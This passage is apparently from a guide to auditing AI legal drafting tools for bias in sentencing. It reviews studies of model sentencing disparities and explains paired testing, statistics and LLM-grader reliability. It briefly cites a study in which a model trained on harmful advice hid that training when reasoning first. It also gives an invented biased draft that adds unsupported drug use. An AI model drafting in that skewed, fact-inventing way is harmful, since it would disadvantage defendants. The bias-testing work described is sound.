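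Some studies found little or no difference. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments Across Gender, Family Status*, gave two open models a realistic Polish theft case. They used every combination of 50 invented people, two genders and zero to five children, which made 600 prompts per model. Llama 2 gave men an average of 5.67 months and women 5.53, and Mixtral gave men 7.51 and women 6.78. Neither gap was statistically significant, though Mixtral's was large enough that a bigger sample might have confirmed it.

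Llama 2 also gave slightly longer sentences to defendants with more children, on average 5.28 months for those with none and 5.90 for those with five. This would surprise a defence lawyer, who would normally present dependent children as a reason for leniency. However, the paper gives the same averages and test results for the effect of the stolen item's value, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The abstract stresses the treatment of mothers, but the reported tests do not examine gender and children together.

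One answer the researchers excluded is more revealing than the averages. Instead of a judgment, the model wrote a few lines of computer code that set the sentence at six months for a woman and eight months for anyone else. The researchers reasonably discarded it because it was not a legal text, but testers should still read the outputs they exclude, since these can contain the clearest evidence of bias.

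### Virtue, prestige and sympathy

Lawyers on both sides use a person's character to influence a sentence, so how models judge character also matters for drafting. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran each version of several short scenarios ten times on five models. In one, a classmate either returned a student's iPad or broke it. The models rated the student's morality 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken, compared with 0.5 points higher among people in an earlier experiment. A prosecution draft could overstate a victim's goodness in the same way. Unlike people, the models did not rate a sexual assault victim as less moral when she had consented to some intimacy beforehand.

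Liu also varied whether an embezzler who stole from patients was a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 recommended about 13 months more for the doctor. The gap was three months or less for two versions of ChatGPT and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the longer sentence sometimes going to the doctor and sometimes to the receptionist. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. People in an earlier study gave the higher-status defendant about eight months more. With ten runs per version of the case, the smaller gaps could easily be noise. A doctor who steals from patients also arguably betrays a greater trust, so a longer sentence is not clearly biased.

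In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether sympathy for a defendant influences GPT-4o's decisions. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. His attitude had no legal bearing on the appeal, but it influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of his attitude, as law students had done.

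That is useful in an appeal about a point of law, but it could be a weakness in sentencing, where remorse and later conduct are often legitimate mitigation. A model that discounts them might understate the mitigation in every client's defence memorandum.

Wu's results from 20 newer models suggest that a defendant's personal statement can affect the verdict, though in no consistent direction. Wu wrote 500 disputed cases with the help of GPT-5.4 and had each model play twelve jurors with different political views. Verdicts ranged from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime). Adding the defendant's statement left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 per cent of decisions. It lowered the average severity in five models, most in Gemini 3 Flash, and raised it in the other 15, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

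Wu's simulated jurors were also harsher on defendants whose background was opposite to their own. The prompt assigned each juror a political identity, so part of this bias may come from acting out the role. A drafting prompt also assigns a role, such as "experienced prosecutor", and could bring in prejudices the model associates with that role.

The table compares these results. A plus sign means a harsher outcome for the person or version named first.

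| Study | Models | Sample | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs on Trial* | 15 in main analysis | 1,100 judgments, 161 factor values | Gay or bisexual v. heterosexual defendant | +1 to +5% in at least four models, −3% in at least one |
| *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* | 6 | 3,236 outputs | Heterosexual v. LGBTQ defendant | Longer sentences on average |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,304 responses | White v. Black defendant | Harsher judgments of guilt |
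| Struniawski and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, Mixtral | 1,125 valid answers | Man v. woman | +0.1 and +0.7 months, neither significant |
| Liu | 5, of which 4 answered | 10 runs per version | Doctor v. receptionist | −3 to +13 months |
| Posner and Saran | GPT-4o in main experiment | Compared with 31 judges | Unsympathetic v. sympathetic defendant | No effect on the appeal |
| Wu | 20 | 500 cases, 432,000 decisions | With v. without defendant's statement | −0.5 to +0.6 points out of 15 |

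The studies differ in country, crime, model and wording, so their results do not refute one another. But they make it risky to assume that models always disfavour the group that courts have treated worst. A tester who checks only whether Black or gay defendants do worse could miss a gap in the other direction, or mistake that gap for fairness.

### Closer to the average judge, far from the real sentence

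Two of the studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether models are good at sentencing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) sentenced defendants in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. Compared with the judges' own sentences, the models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average. In JudiFair, the average recommendation was 65 months away from the real sentence.

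Much of the contrast could come from the choice of benchmark. Suppose judges give an average of 60 months in a case, and a typical judge is 20 months away from that average. A model that always recommends 75 months is closer to the average than the typical judge, even though it is 15 months too harsh every time. JudiFair instead compares each recommendation with the sentence that one court imposed. In this example, even a model that always recommended the average of 60 months would typically be off by 20 months.

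That alone can't explain an error of more than five years, but JudiFair was also a harder test. It used real cases with widely varying sentence lengths and tested mostly weaker models. The Haifa researchers tried several kinds of prompt, including some with worked examples and some with instructions to reason step by step, while the JudiFair prompt required an immediate answer.

The JudiFair prompt may also have made the models harsher. It told them to assume that any sentencing factor not mentioned in the file, such as surrender or remorse, did not exist. If the court knew of such a factor but the file omitted it, the model's sentence would be too long. The prompt's sample answer gave a 180-month sentence for homicide, which may have drawn some models towards that number. The errors do lean upward, since they averaged 219 per cent of the real sentence and a recommendation that is too short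 can be off by at most 100 per cent. Short sentences inflate the average, though, because recommending 24 months instead of 6 is an error of 300 per cent.

Neither benchmark measures equal treatment. The judges' average could be biased. A model could also stay close to that average while adding three months to every sentence for one group, because three months is small compared with the usual spread among judges.

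## How to run a paired test on a drafting tool

The surest way to find out whether a drafting tool treats comparable defendants alike is to test its drafts. In a paired test, the tester gives the tool two versions of one case file that differ only in an identity cue, such as the defendant's name, and compares the two drafts.

In this hypothetical example, a public defender's office tests a drafting tool before its lawyers use it for sentencing memoranda. The office picks 40 case files, makes one version of each with a White defendant and one with a Black defendant, and generates 10 drafts per version, or 800 in total. It then counts the words about personal mitigation in each draft. The calculations apply to any test of the same design.

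### From job applications to language models

Paired testing comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send decision-makers written applications that differ only in details suggesting race or gender. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with White-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, trace such experiments back at least fifty years and note that they have also been used to study housing and prosecutors' charging decisions.

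Gaebler and colleagues then applied the method to language models. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and asked the models to rate each applicant from 1 to 5.

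A tester can use the same case file under two names as often as necessary, because a model in a new session has no record of the previous one. This keeps differences between cases from affecting the comparison. Researchers who test employers usually have to vary the rest of the CV or send each version to a different employer, because an employer would notice the same CV under two names.

### Choosing the task and the case files

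The test should match how lawyers will use the tool, including the product, the prompt, and any instructions about role and length. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) concludes from tests of hiring, lending and medical decisions that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it covers. A good result with a defence prompt is therefore weak evidence about a prosecution prompt.

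It's best to write the prompt using a practice file that isn't part of the test. *Hiding in Plain Sight* refined its prompt on a fictional arrest report before using the real ones. A tester who adjusts the prompt while looking at the test results may unintentionally keep adjusting it until a gap appears or disappears.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make repeated drafts vary less, unless the lower setting is the one under study. For example, at its normal setting a tool might mention an illness in 55 per cent of drafts for one defendant and 45 per cent for another. At a temperature of zero, it might always mention the illness for the first defendant and never for the second, which would greatly exaggerate the gap that lawyers' clients face.

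Many current models can reason before they answer, and whether they do so can also affect the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on harmful advice. The effect of the training barely showed in the model's answers when it reasoned first, but showed clearly when reasoning was switched off. A test of a drafting tool should use the same setting as the lawyers who will use it, or both settings if lawyers can choose.

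Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the tester should save the exact model identifier with every draft. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit after a year. The responses from the first round had no identifier, so the researchers had to rely on their old collection code to determine which model had produced them.

The case files should be a random sample of the kinds of case the tool will handle. Real files are best because they contain the contradictions and irrelevant details that a drafter has to sort through. An office could use its own closed cases if it has permission and can protect confidentiality, or ask lawyers to write realistic composites. The number of different files matters more than the number of drafts. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests but used only 12 basic profiles in each field, which they acknowledge limits how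 far their results generalise.

The sample should leave out files in which the trait matters legally, as *LLMs on Trial* did. Those files need a separate test in which lawyers judge the quality of each argument.

### Changing the defendant's identity and nothing else

Each cue needs its own test, because a tool may respond to dialect but not to names, and a test that changes both at once can't show which one mattered. The office in the example changes the defendant's name and stated race together because its real files contain both.

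A tester should also check that the tool recognises the cue. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models, separately from the ratings, to identify each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 per cent of the time. If a model can't tell which group a name suggests, a tester who finds no gap learns little about how the model treats that group.

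A single name can have associations of its own, such as with a famous person or a social class. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, took twenty full names for each combination of race and gender from North Carolina's public voter file. They found that individual names had little effect beyond that of the group, but Kim and colleagues' study of public comments found more variation. The office gives each case file its own pair of names, so 40 names represent each group. Differences between names then add to the variation between case files, so the margin of error accounts for them.

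The rest of the file has to fit the new name. Gaebler and colleagues changed pronouns and titles, replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse universities, and used placeholders for details such as a husband or an ethnic background. Sentencing files contain more of these details, including relatives' surnames, birthplaces, churches and photographs. After replacing them, the tester can use document-comparison software to confirm that the two versions differ only where intended.

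Even a harmless edit can change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9 per cent of the time. When they reworded one sentence without altering its meaning, the answer changed 14.1 per cent of the time, so the model was not clearly reacting to gender.

A tester who counts how often drafts change needs a third version of each file, with a harmless edit, for comparison. It should be about as large as the identity change, because Yang and colleagues found that answers changed more often when a paraphrase altered more of the text. The office's test depends less on this comparison because it measures a gap in one direction. Random effects of wording will lengthen some drafts for White defendants and some for Black defendants, and should largely cancel out across 40 files.

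### Collecting and scoring the drafts

Every draft should start in a new session, with any memory feature switched off, and the two versions should never appear in the same prompt. The tester should also generate the drafts in random order, so that if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change affects both groups about equally.

Whoever scores the drafts should not know the defendant's group. An assistant can replace names, pronouns and stated race with neutral placeholders, give each draft a random number, and keep the key until the scoring is finished. Blinding matters even for a word count, because the scorer has to decide which paragraphs count as personal mitigation, and a scorer who expects bias may decide differently for the two groups. Asking scorers to guess the defendant's race will show whether the blinding worked. Blinding will sometimes fail, for example when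 a draft discusses racism.

The office should write down its analysis before it generates any drafts. There are so many ways to divide up 800 drafts that a determined tester could find a gap somewhere or make one vanish. A short plan might contain four points:

- The main result is the average gap in words of personal mitigation between the White and Black versions.
- The equivalence margin is 100 words in either direction, and the whole 95 per cent interval must fall inside it.
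- The office will replace refusals and incomplete drafts, and report how many there were for each group.
- Any other pattern is a lead for a new test and not a finding.

The rule on refusals matters because a tool might refuse more often for one group, and this wouldn't be visible in the remaining drafts. Weaker models can produce many unusable answers. Gaebler and colleagues found that one model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave unusable answers in nearly a quarter of cases. Testers can still add analyses they think of later, as long as they label them as additions. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting data, then ran five further analyses and reported them separately.

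### Calculating the gap

For each case file, the office takes the average length of personal mitigation in the 10 drafts for the White defendant and subtracts the average for the Black defendant. A file with a long medical history might produce 1,500 words in both versions and a thin file only 400, but the subtraction removes this difference between files. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions.

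Suppose the 40 differences average 60 words, with more mitigation for the White defendants. This average is uncertain for two reasons. The tool's true gap varies between cases, with a standard deviation of 120 words, and repeated drafts from the same file vary with a standard deviation of 200 words. Averaging 10 drafts cuts the variance from repetition to a tenth, but both versions contribute some. The observed gaps therefore have a standard deviation of:

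√(120² + 2 × 200² / 10) = √22,400 ≈ 150 words

Dividing the standard deviation by √40 gives a standard error of about 24 words. With 40 case files, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.02 standard errors on each side of the average, from about 12 to 108 words. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant. If there were no true gap, the chance of seeing one at least this large would be about 1.5 per cent (*p* = 0.015).

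The office can get the same estimate from a regression like the one for the charging memos, with a separate baseline for each case file:

words = aᵢ + b × White + error

Here aᵢ is the baseline for case file i, and b is the average gap of 60 words. The regression is more convenient than subtraction when some drafts are missing or the test has more than two versions.

Because drafts from the same case file are related, the standard error needs an adjustment known as clustering. If the software treats all 800 drafts as independent, it will report a standard error of about 15 words and an interval of 31 to 89. The office would then wrongly conclude that the gap is safely below 100 words. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error three times as large.

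The separate baselines also prevent a simpler mistake. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, new wording in the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points. But the Black and White names were on different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared like with like.

### More case files or more drafts?

Extra drafts are much easier to produce than extra case files, but they help less because they reduce only the variation between repeated drafts. Extra case files also reduce the variation between cases. The table shows the interval around an average gap of 60 words for five designs.

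| Case files | Drafts per version | Total drafts | 95 per cent interval (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 800 | 12 to 108 |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 21 to 99 |
| 80 | 5 | 800 | 21 to 99 |
| 80 | 10 | 1,600 | 27 to 93 |
| 400 | 10 | 8,000 | 45 to 75 |

Doubling the number of case files and halving the repeats improves the result as much as generating ten times as many drafts from the original 40 files. This matters if lawyers score the drafts, because 800 eight-page drafts already come to 6,400 pages.

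Testers can also work out in advance how many files they need. Power is the probability that a test will detect a true gap of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. Miller's formula, adapted to this test, gives the number of case files needed to detect a 60-word gap at the 5 per cent level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22,400 / 60² ≈ 49

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. A small-sample correction raises the requirement to about 51 files. With only 40 files, the office had about a 70 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 60 words, so its significant result involved some luck. Generating 100 drafts per version would reduce the requirement only to about 34 files. The office would need almost 200 files to detect a gap of 30 words with 10 drafts per version.

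These calculations need rough values for both kinds of variation, which a pilot with a few files can provide. In their pilot, Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same applicant varied by about half a point on the five-point scale, and judged their full experiment could detect differences of 0.1 points.

### When a gap is small enough to ignore

A statistically significant gap may be too small to matter, and a test with few cases may miss a serious one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that smaller versions of models work as well as the originals, warns that a non-significant result often just reflects too little data. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, criticise fairness tests of insurance and lending for the same reason. To show that a tool treats two groups alike, a tester has to set an equivalence margin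 in advance and show that the whole plausible range of gaps falls within it.

The average gap is 60 words, but its interval runs from 12 to 108, past the office's margin of 100, so the tool does not pass. Huang and Hooker propose three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. This result belongs in the third category because the true gap could be on either side of the margin. With 400 case files and the same average, the interval would be 45 to 75 words. The tool would then pass, although the test would also have given very strong evidence that a gap exists.

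The choice of interval can decide whether the tool passes. The standard equivalence test, which comes from drug regulation, allows a 5 per cent risk of error on each side and so uses a 90 per cent interval. In this example that interval runs from 20.1 to 99.9 words, so the tool would pass, just inside the 100-word limit. The office's 95 per cent interval is stricter. Either interval is defensible, but only if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

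The margin itself is harder to justify. Vohra and Ravikiran used the size of the gaps published in an earlier study, which makes sense for checking that study but doesn't show that smaller gaps are harmless. For sentencing, Meixner's estimate of about 16 months per 1,000 words is a rough guide. If the words themselves caused the difference, 100 words would make a difference of about seven weeks in prison, and many defence lawyers would therefore want a smaller margin.

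A smaller margin requires more cases. Even if the tool had no gap, it would have only about a one-in-ten chance of meeting a 50-word margin with 40 files. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take nearly 100 files.

### Testing several traits

The office may also want to test for bias by gender, age, religion, dialect and other traits. If it tests 20 traits at the 5 per cent level and the tool treats every group alike, it should still expect one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

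The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each *p*-value has to be below 0.0025. The Holm correction offers the same protection and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, flagging gaps until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is instead designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5 per cent of the gaps it flags. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05/20, and flags every gap up to the highest rank whose *p*-value meets its limit.

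In the table, the office has tested 20 traits, and the 16 that are not listed have *p*-values above 0.05.

| Trait | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Immigration status | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| Occupation | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| Race | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |

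Bonferroni and Holm flag only dialect, while Benjamini–Hochberg also flags immigration status and occupation. None flags the 60-word racial gap, which looked convincing on its own. Bonferroni and Holm are stricter, so they suit a public accusation against a vendor. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening that the office will follow up with new case files.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but also makes real gaps easier to miss. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 traits, the office would need about 93 case files instead of 49 to have the same chance of detecting a 60-word gap. If race is its main concern, it can name race as the main comparison in advance, test it at the full 5 per cent level, and use the other 19 traits for screening. Vohra and Ravikiran did something similar, with one main test and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across 36 comparisons.

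The office doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons to claim that the tool passes for all 20 traits, because the tool has to meet the margin for every trait separately. The office does need more case files, since even a fair tool could miss the margin by chance on any one of them.

### Control cases

A test may find no gap because it can't detect one. To rule this out, the office can add control cases with a legally relevant change that ought to alter the draft, such as a hospital record showing that the defendant has advanced heart disease. A competent defence memorandum should discuss the illness whatever the defendant's race. If the drafts stay the same, the tool is ignoring important parts of the file, and finding no racial gap is little evidence that it is unbiased. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the severe legal flaws served as this kind of control by showing that the model's scores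 could respond to the facts of a case.

Other controls should produce no gap. The office could replace one White-sounding name with another and run the same analysis. A large gap would mean something is wrong with the names, the scoring or the calculation. Kaplan similarly compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model.

The office can also plant a gap of known size. Before the scorers see the drafts, an assistant could delete about 100 words of personal mitigation from a copy of every draft in one group, then check that the measured gap changes by about 100 words. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a difference of 0.50 rank positions in their medical test, their analysis recovered 0.48. But they could not reliably distinguish planted differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the published gap they wanted to check was 0.067. Their controls support their conclusions about large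 gaps better than their conclusions about small ones.

A legally relevant change can also show whether the tool gives the same fact equal weight for each group. Suppose the hospital record adds 150 words to the drafts for White defendants but 90 to those for Black defendants. That 60-word difference would be stronger evidence of prejudice than a general gap in length, because it concerns one documented fact that matters equally to both groups. It is also harder to measure, because it combines the variation from four sets of drafts. If the office added the record to only 10 case files, the margin of error would be at least 90 words. Reducing it to about 40 words would require adding the record to all 40 files.

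## How to measure prejudice in the wording of a draft

The office's test counted words, but two memoranda of equal length can portray clients very differently. One might present a robber as a man who fell ill, and the other as a man who chose crime. Testers need to know which differences in wording to look for and how to score them.

### What can differ when two drafts ask for the same sentence

Suppose a 23-year-old man has pleaded guilty to robbing a shop. According to the case file, the warehouse where he had worked for two years closed five weeks before the robbery. A clinic had diagnosed him with depression and put him on a waiting list. He has kept every appointment in eight months on release, and the pretrial officer sees no risk to public safety. The file contains nothing about drugs, and it includes Court of Appeals decisions that upheld shorter sentences on similar facts.

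The office gives a drafting tool two versions of this file that differ only in the man's name, and asks for a defence argument. These invented passages show what might come back:

> Draft A: The defendant robbed the shop five weeks after the closure of the warehouse where he had worked for two years. His clinic had diagnosed depression and put him on a waiting list for treatment. He has kept every appointment in eight months on release and poses no risk to public safety. The Court of Appeals has upheld shorter sentences on similar facts. A sentence of eighteen months is enough.

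> Draft B: The defendant made a series of bad decisions after losing his job and turned to robbery. He reports that he was struggling with depression and drug use at the time. He appears to have complied with the terms of his release so far, although he may need close supervision to keep the community safe. Some courts have been lenient in comparable cases. Eighteen months would be appropriate.

| Difference | Draft A | Draft B |
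|---|---|---|
| Facts omitted | None of the main ones | Two years of work, the clinic's diagnosis, the waiting list |
| Space for mitigation | Three full sentences | One sentence and parts of two others |
| Blame | Circumstances: a closure and untreated illness | Character: "bad decisions" |
| Danger | "No risk to public safety" | "Close supervision to keep the community safe" |
| Certainty | States the facts directly | "Reports", "appears", "may" |
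| Invented detail | None | Drug use |
| Legal authority | The Court of Appeals | "Some courts" |

Draft B is three words longer, so it would score slightly better on a simple word count. The omissions and the invented drug use are the easiest faults to prove, because a tester can check them against the file. Assessing blame and certainty takes more judgement. For example, a careful lawyer might write "he reports" when the defendant is the only source, but here the clinic had confirmed the illness.

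Because repeated drafts vary, the office has to score each feature in all 800 drafts and compare the averages for the two groups.

### Word lists and sentiment scores

The simplest method is to count words from a fixed list. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to career advice from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, using 30 prompts and introducing the user each time as one of eight combinations of age, gender and birthplace. The study counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", polite expressions, and negative words. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older women born in the United States, but by at most half a hedging word per answer. The paper describes its results as exploratory, and it made 224 comparisons without correcting for the number, so about 11 would look significant by chance.

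The program's list of negative words includes "risk". The program ignores the rest of the sentence, so it counts "no risk to public safety" as negative. Suppose the office makes a list for claims of danger with "risk", "threat", "dangerous" and "public safety". Draft A gets two hits for saying that the defendant poses "no risk to public safety". Draft B gets none, although it suggests that he is a danger to the community, so the list wrongly ranks Draft A as the one that portrays him as more dangerous.

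It's better for the office to read a random sample of the matches and count how many are genuine than to have the program ignore words that follow "no" or "not". With that rule, the program would miss "he is no small risk to the public". Word lists work best for terms that are objectionable in almost any context, such as racial slurs. They can't detect a missing diagnosis unless someone writes a separate list for each case file.

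Sentiment scores may be reasonable for career advice, but they can mislead in sentencing arguments because good mitigation is often grim. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used VADER, a program that gives words positive or negative values and combines them into a score between −1 and 1. Brent Richards's lawyer described beatings, crack cocaine and a boy hiding under a bed, details that would lower the memorandum's score while helping his case. A higher score for one group could therefore mean that the drafting tool left out their suffering.

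### Trained readers and blind comparisons

Trained readers can find omissions and inventions if they have the case file. The office would write a codebook that defines each feature, and two lawyers would apply it separately to blinded drafts. For mitigation, they could use Meixner's thirteen categories. The office should report how well the lawyers agree, because it is easy to tell whether a draft mentions the diagnosis, but whether it blames the defendant's character is partly a matter of opinion.

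The percentage of matching answers can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose each lawyer marks 10 of 100 drafts as suggesting danger, and they give the same answer for 90 drafts. Two people marking 10 drafts each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's κ removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

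Researchers usually call a κ of 0.44 moderate agreement. The two lawyers agreed on only five of the 15 drafts that either of them marked. A high κ doesn't guarantee that the readers are right, since they may share assumptions about who is dangerous.

In a blind comparison, lawyers read two drafts from the same case file, without identity cues and in random order, and choose the one that would serve the client better. This is the most direct test of whether the drafts advocate equally well, and it can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to put in the codebook. But lawyers may prefer a polished style to a more complete argument, and their choice alone doesn't show what was wrong with the other draft. The office would also need many pairs. With one pair from each of 40 case files, the lawyers would have to prefer the same group's draft at least 27 times for the result to be significant at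 the 5 per cent level.

The form of the question can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that the choice between rating and ranking produced effects about as large as the demographic ones. The study measured models' decisions, not lawyers' opinions, but the office should still choose one format before anyone reads a draft.

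### Unfinished sentences

A tester can also give the model the case file and the start of a sentence, such as "The defendant robbed the shop because he", and see how the model completes it. The ending "had lost his job" attributes the robbery to circumstances, while "wanted easy money" attributes it to character. Hofmann and colleagues used prompts like this to find prejudice about dialect.

Completions are short, so a tester can collect hundreds for each file, and with some models the tester can also see the probability of each possible next word. This makes the method good at detecting weak tendencies. However, it poses a question that might never come up in the memorandum, and a normal request for a persuasive defence might prevent the harsher answer. If the completions differ between groups, the office should check how the full drafts explain the crime.

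### How reliable are automated graders?

An automated grader can score 800 memoranda far faster than a lawyer, and it may detect that Draft B implies danger without using the word. But its scores can depend on things unrelated to the draft's quality.

One of these is the order of the two texts it compares. For *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles, then asked four graders to choose between pairs of summaries in both orders. When the graders had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed between 24 and 53 per cent of the verdicts. They usually preferred the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse the bias. This might explain why GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer for 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin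 Flip Judge?* (2026) but leaned strongly towards the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). *BayesJudge* also found a very strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The office should show the grader each pair of drafts in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. If the White defendant's draft always came first, the grader's position bias would look like racial bias. Zarei and colleagues reduced order-related disagreements by 44 to 65 per cent by allowing ties and instructing the grader to reflect before choosing. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped matched the reference answer only 60 to 69 per cent of the time.

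Length and presentation also affect graders' judgements. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74 per cent of the decided comparisons, but only 57 per cent once the researchers had made the lengths similar. A grader that favours longer text could turn a small gap in length between two groups into a larger gap in apparent quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders with changes that did not alter an answer's facts, such as an added citation or a note about the author's social group. Unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them.

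Better models help, but they still need checks. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping the order changed 32 per cent of verdicts from the weakest grader and 14.7 per cent from one of the stronger ones. Taking a majority of five votes raised the weakest grader's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that graders can also change individual verdicts with an unchanged prompt, even at a temperature of zero. The same model still won overall in all ten runs, so averages may be more dependable than single scores.

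The comparison of human and AI graders closest to sentencing comes from Redo.io, the platform that writes up statistics for Racial Justice Act claims. Komarla had people and GPT-5 mini score the same 30 reports from 0 to 1. The people had at least upper-level undergraduate training in statistics but weren't necessarily experts. Their average score was 0.76, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.71. The largest gap was on whether reports explained the limits of the data, where people gave 0.94 and GPT-5 mini gave 0.75. GPT-5 mini's scores for comparing the results of different statistical methods varied noticeably when it graded the same report 15 times.

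GPT-5 mini had also written the reports, which could have made it lenient, but it was stricter than the people on most criteria. The similar averages are encouraging, but the grader and the people could still have disagreed about which reports were good.

### Correcting a grader with human labels

A small random sample of human labels can correct a grader's average without anyone reading every draft. Suppose the grader flags 64 of the office's 800 drafts, or 8 per cent, for suggesting danger that the file does not support. Lawyers then label 100 randomly chosen drafts from each group without seeing the grader's answers.

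In this sample of 200, the grader flags 16 drafts and the lawyers flag 22. It has missed eight that they flagged and wrongly flagged two. The human labels are therefore 3 percentage points higher on average:

corrected rate = grader's rate for all drafts + average of (human label − grader's label) in the sample = 8 + 3 = 11 per cent

The correction adds uncertainty, because a different sample would have given a slightly different result. For these 800 drafts, the 95 per cent interval is about 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. The lawyers' labels alone would give a wider interval, about 7.3 to 14.7 per cent, so the grader still adds useful information. To predict the rate in future cases, the office would need a wider interval that also allows for variation between case files.

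The sample has to be random. If the lawyers checked only the drafts that the grader flagged, they would find its false alarms but none of its misses, and would lower the estimate to about 7 per cent instead of raising it to 11.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this correction. In one simulation, the automated labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet 95 per cent confidence intervals that ignored the errors contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. The correction works even with a badly biased automated grader, as long as testers know each document's chance of being chosen for human grading, though a poor grader makes the result less precise.

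*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used the method with 103 human-labelled documents to check a tool that removes signs of race from police reports. The grader was sometimes too strict, for example flagging a person's height, so human labels may also lower an estimate.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per group, and no fewer than 15. Rare faults require more, since 30 drafts would contain only about three of the faults in this example. The labelled drafts also can't include any that the office used to improve the grader's instructions, or the grader will seem more accurate than it is.

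A grader's scores need correcting even when the grader agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect. In one example with simulated scores for two versions of a feedback tool, the grader favoured long answers and rated the plainer version 0.08 points lower out of 25. Correcting the scores with fifteen human labels per version put the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, even though the grader's agreement with the human labels was 0.83.

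### Why the correction must be checked for each group

If a grader is equally harsh on every draft, its error cancels out when the office compares two groups. Errors that differ between groups can create a gap or hide one. This table divides the office's sample by the defendant's race:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the grader flagged | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Misses in the human sample | 1 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 8 of 200 |
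| False alarms in the human sample | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 2 of 200 |
| Corrected rate | 8% | 14% | 11% |

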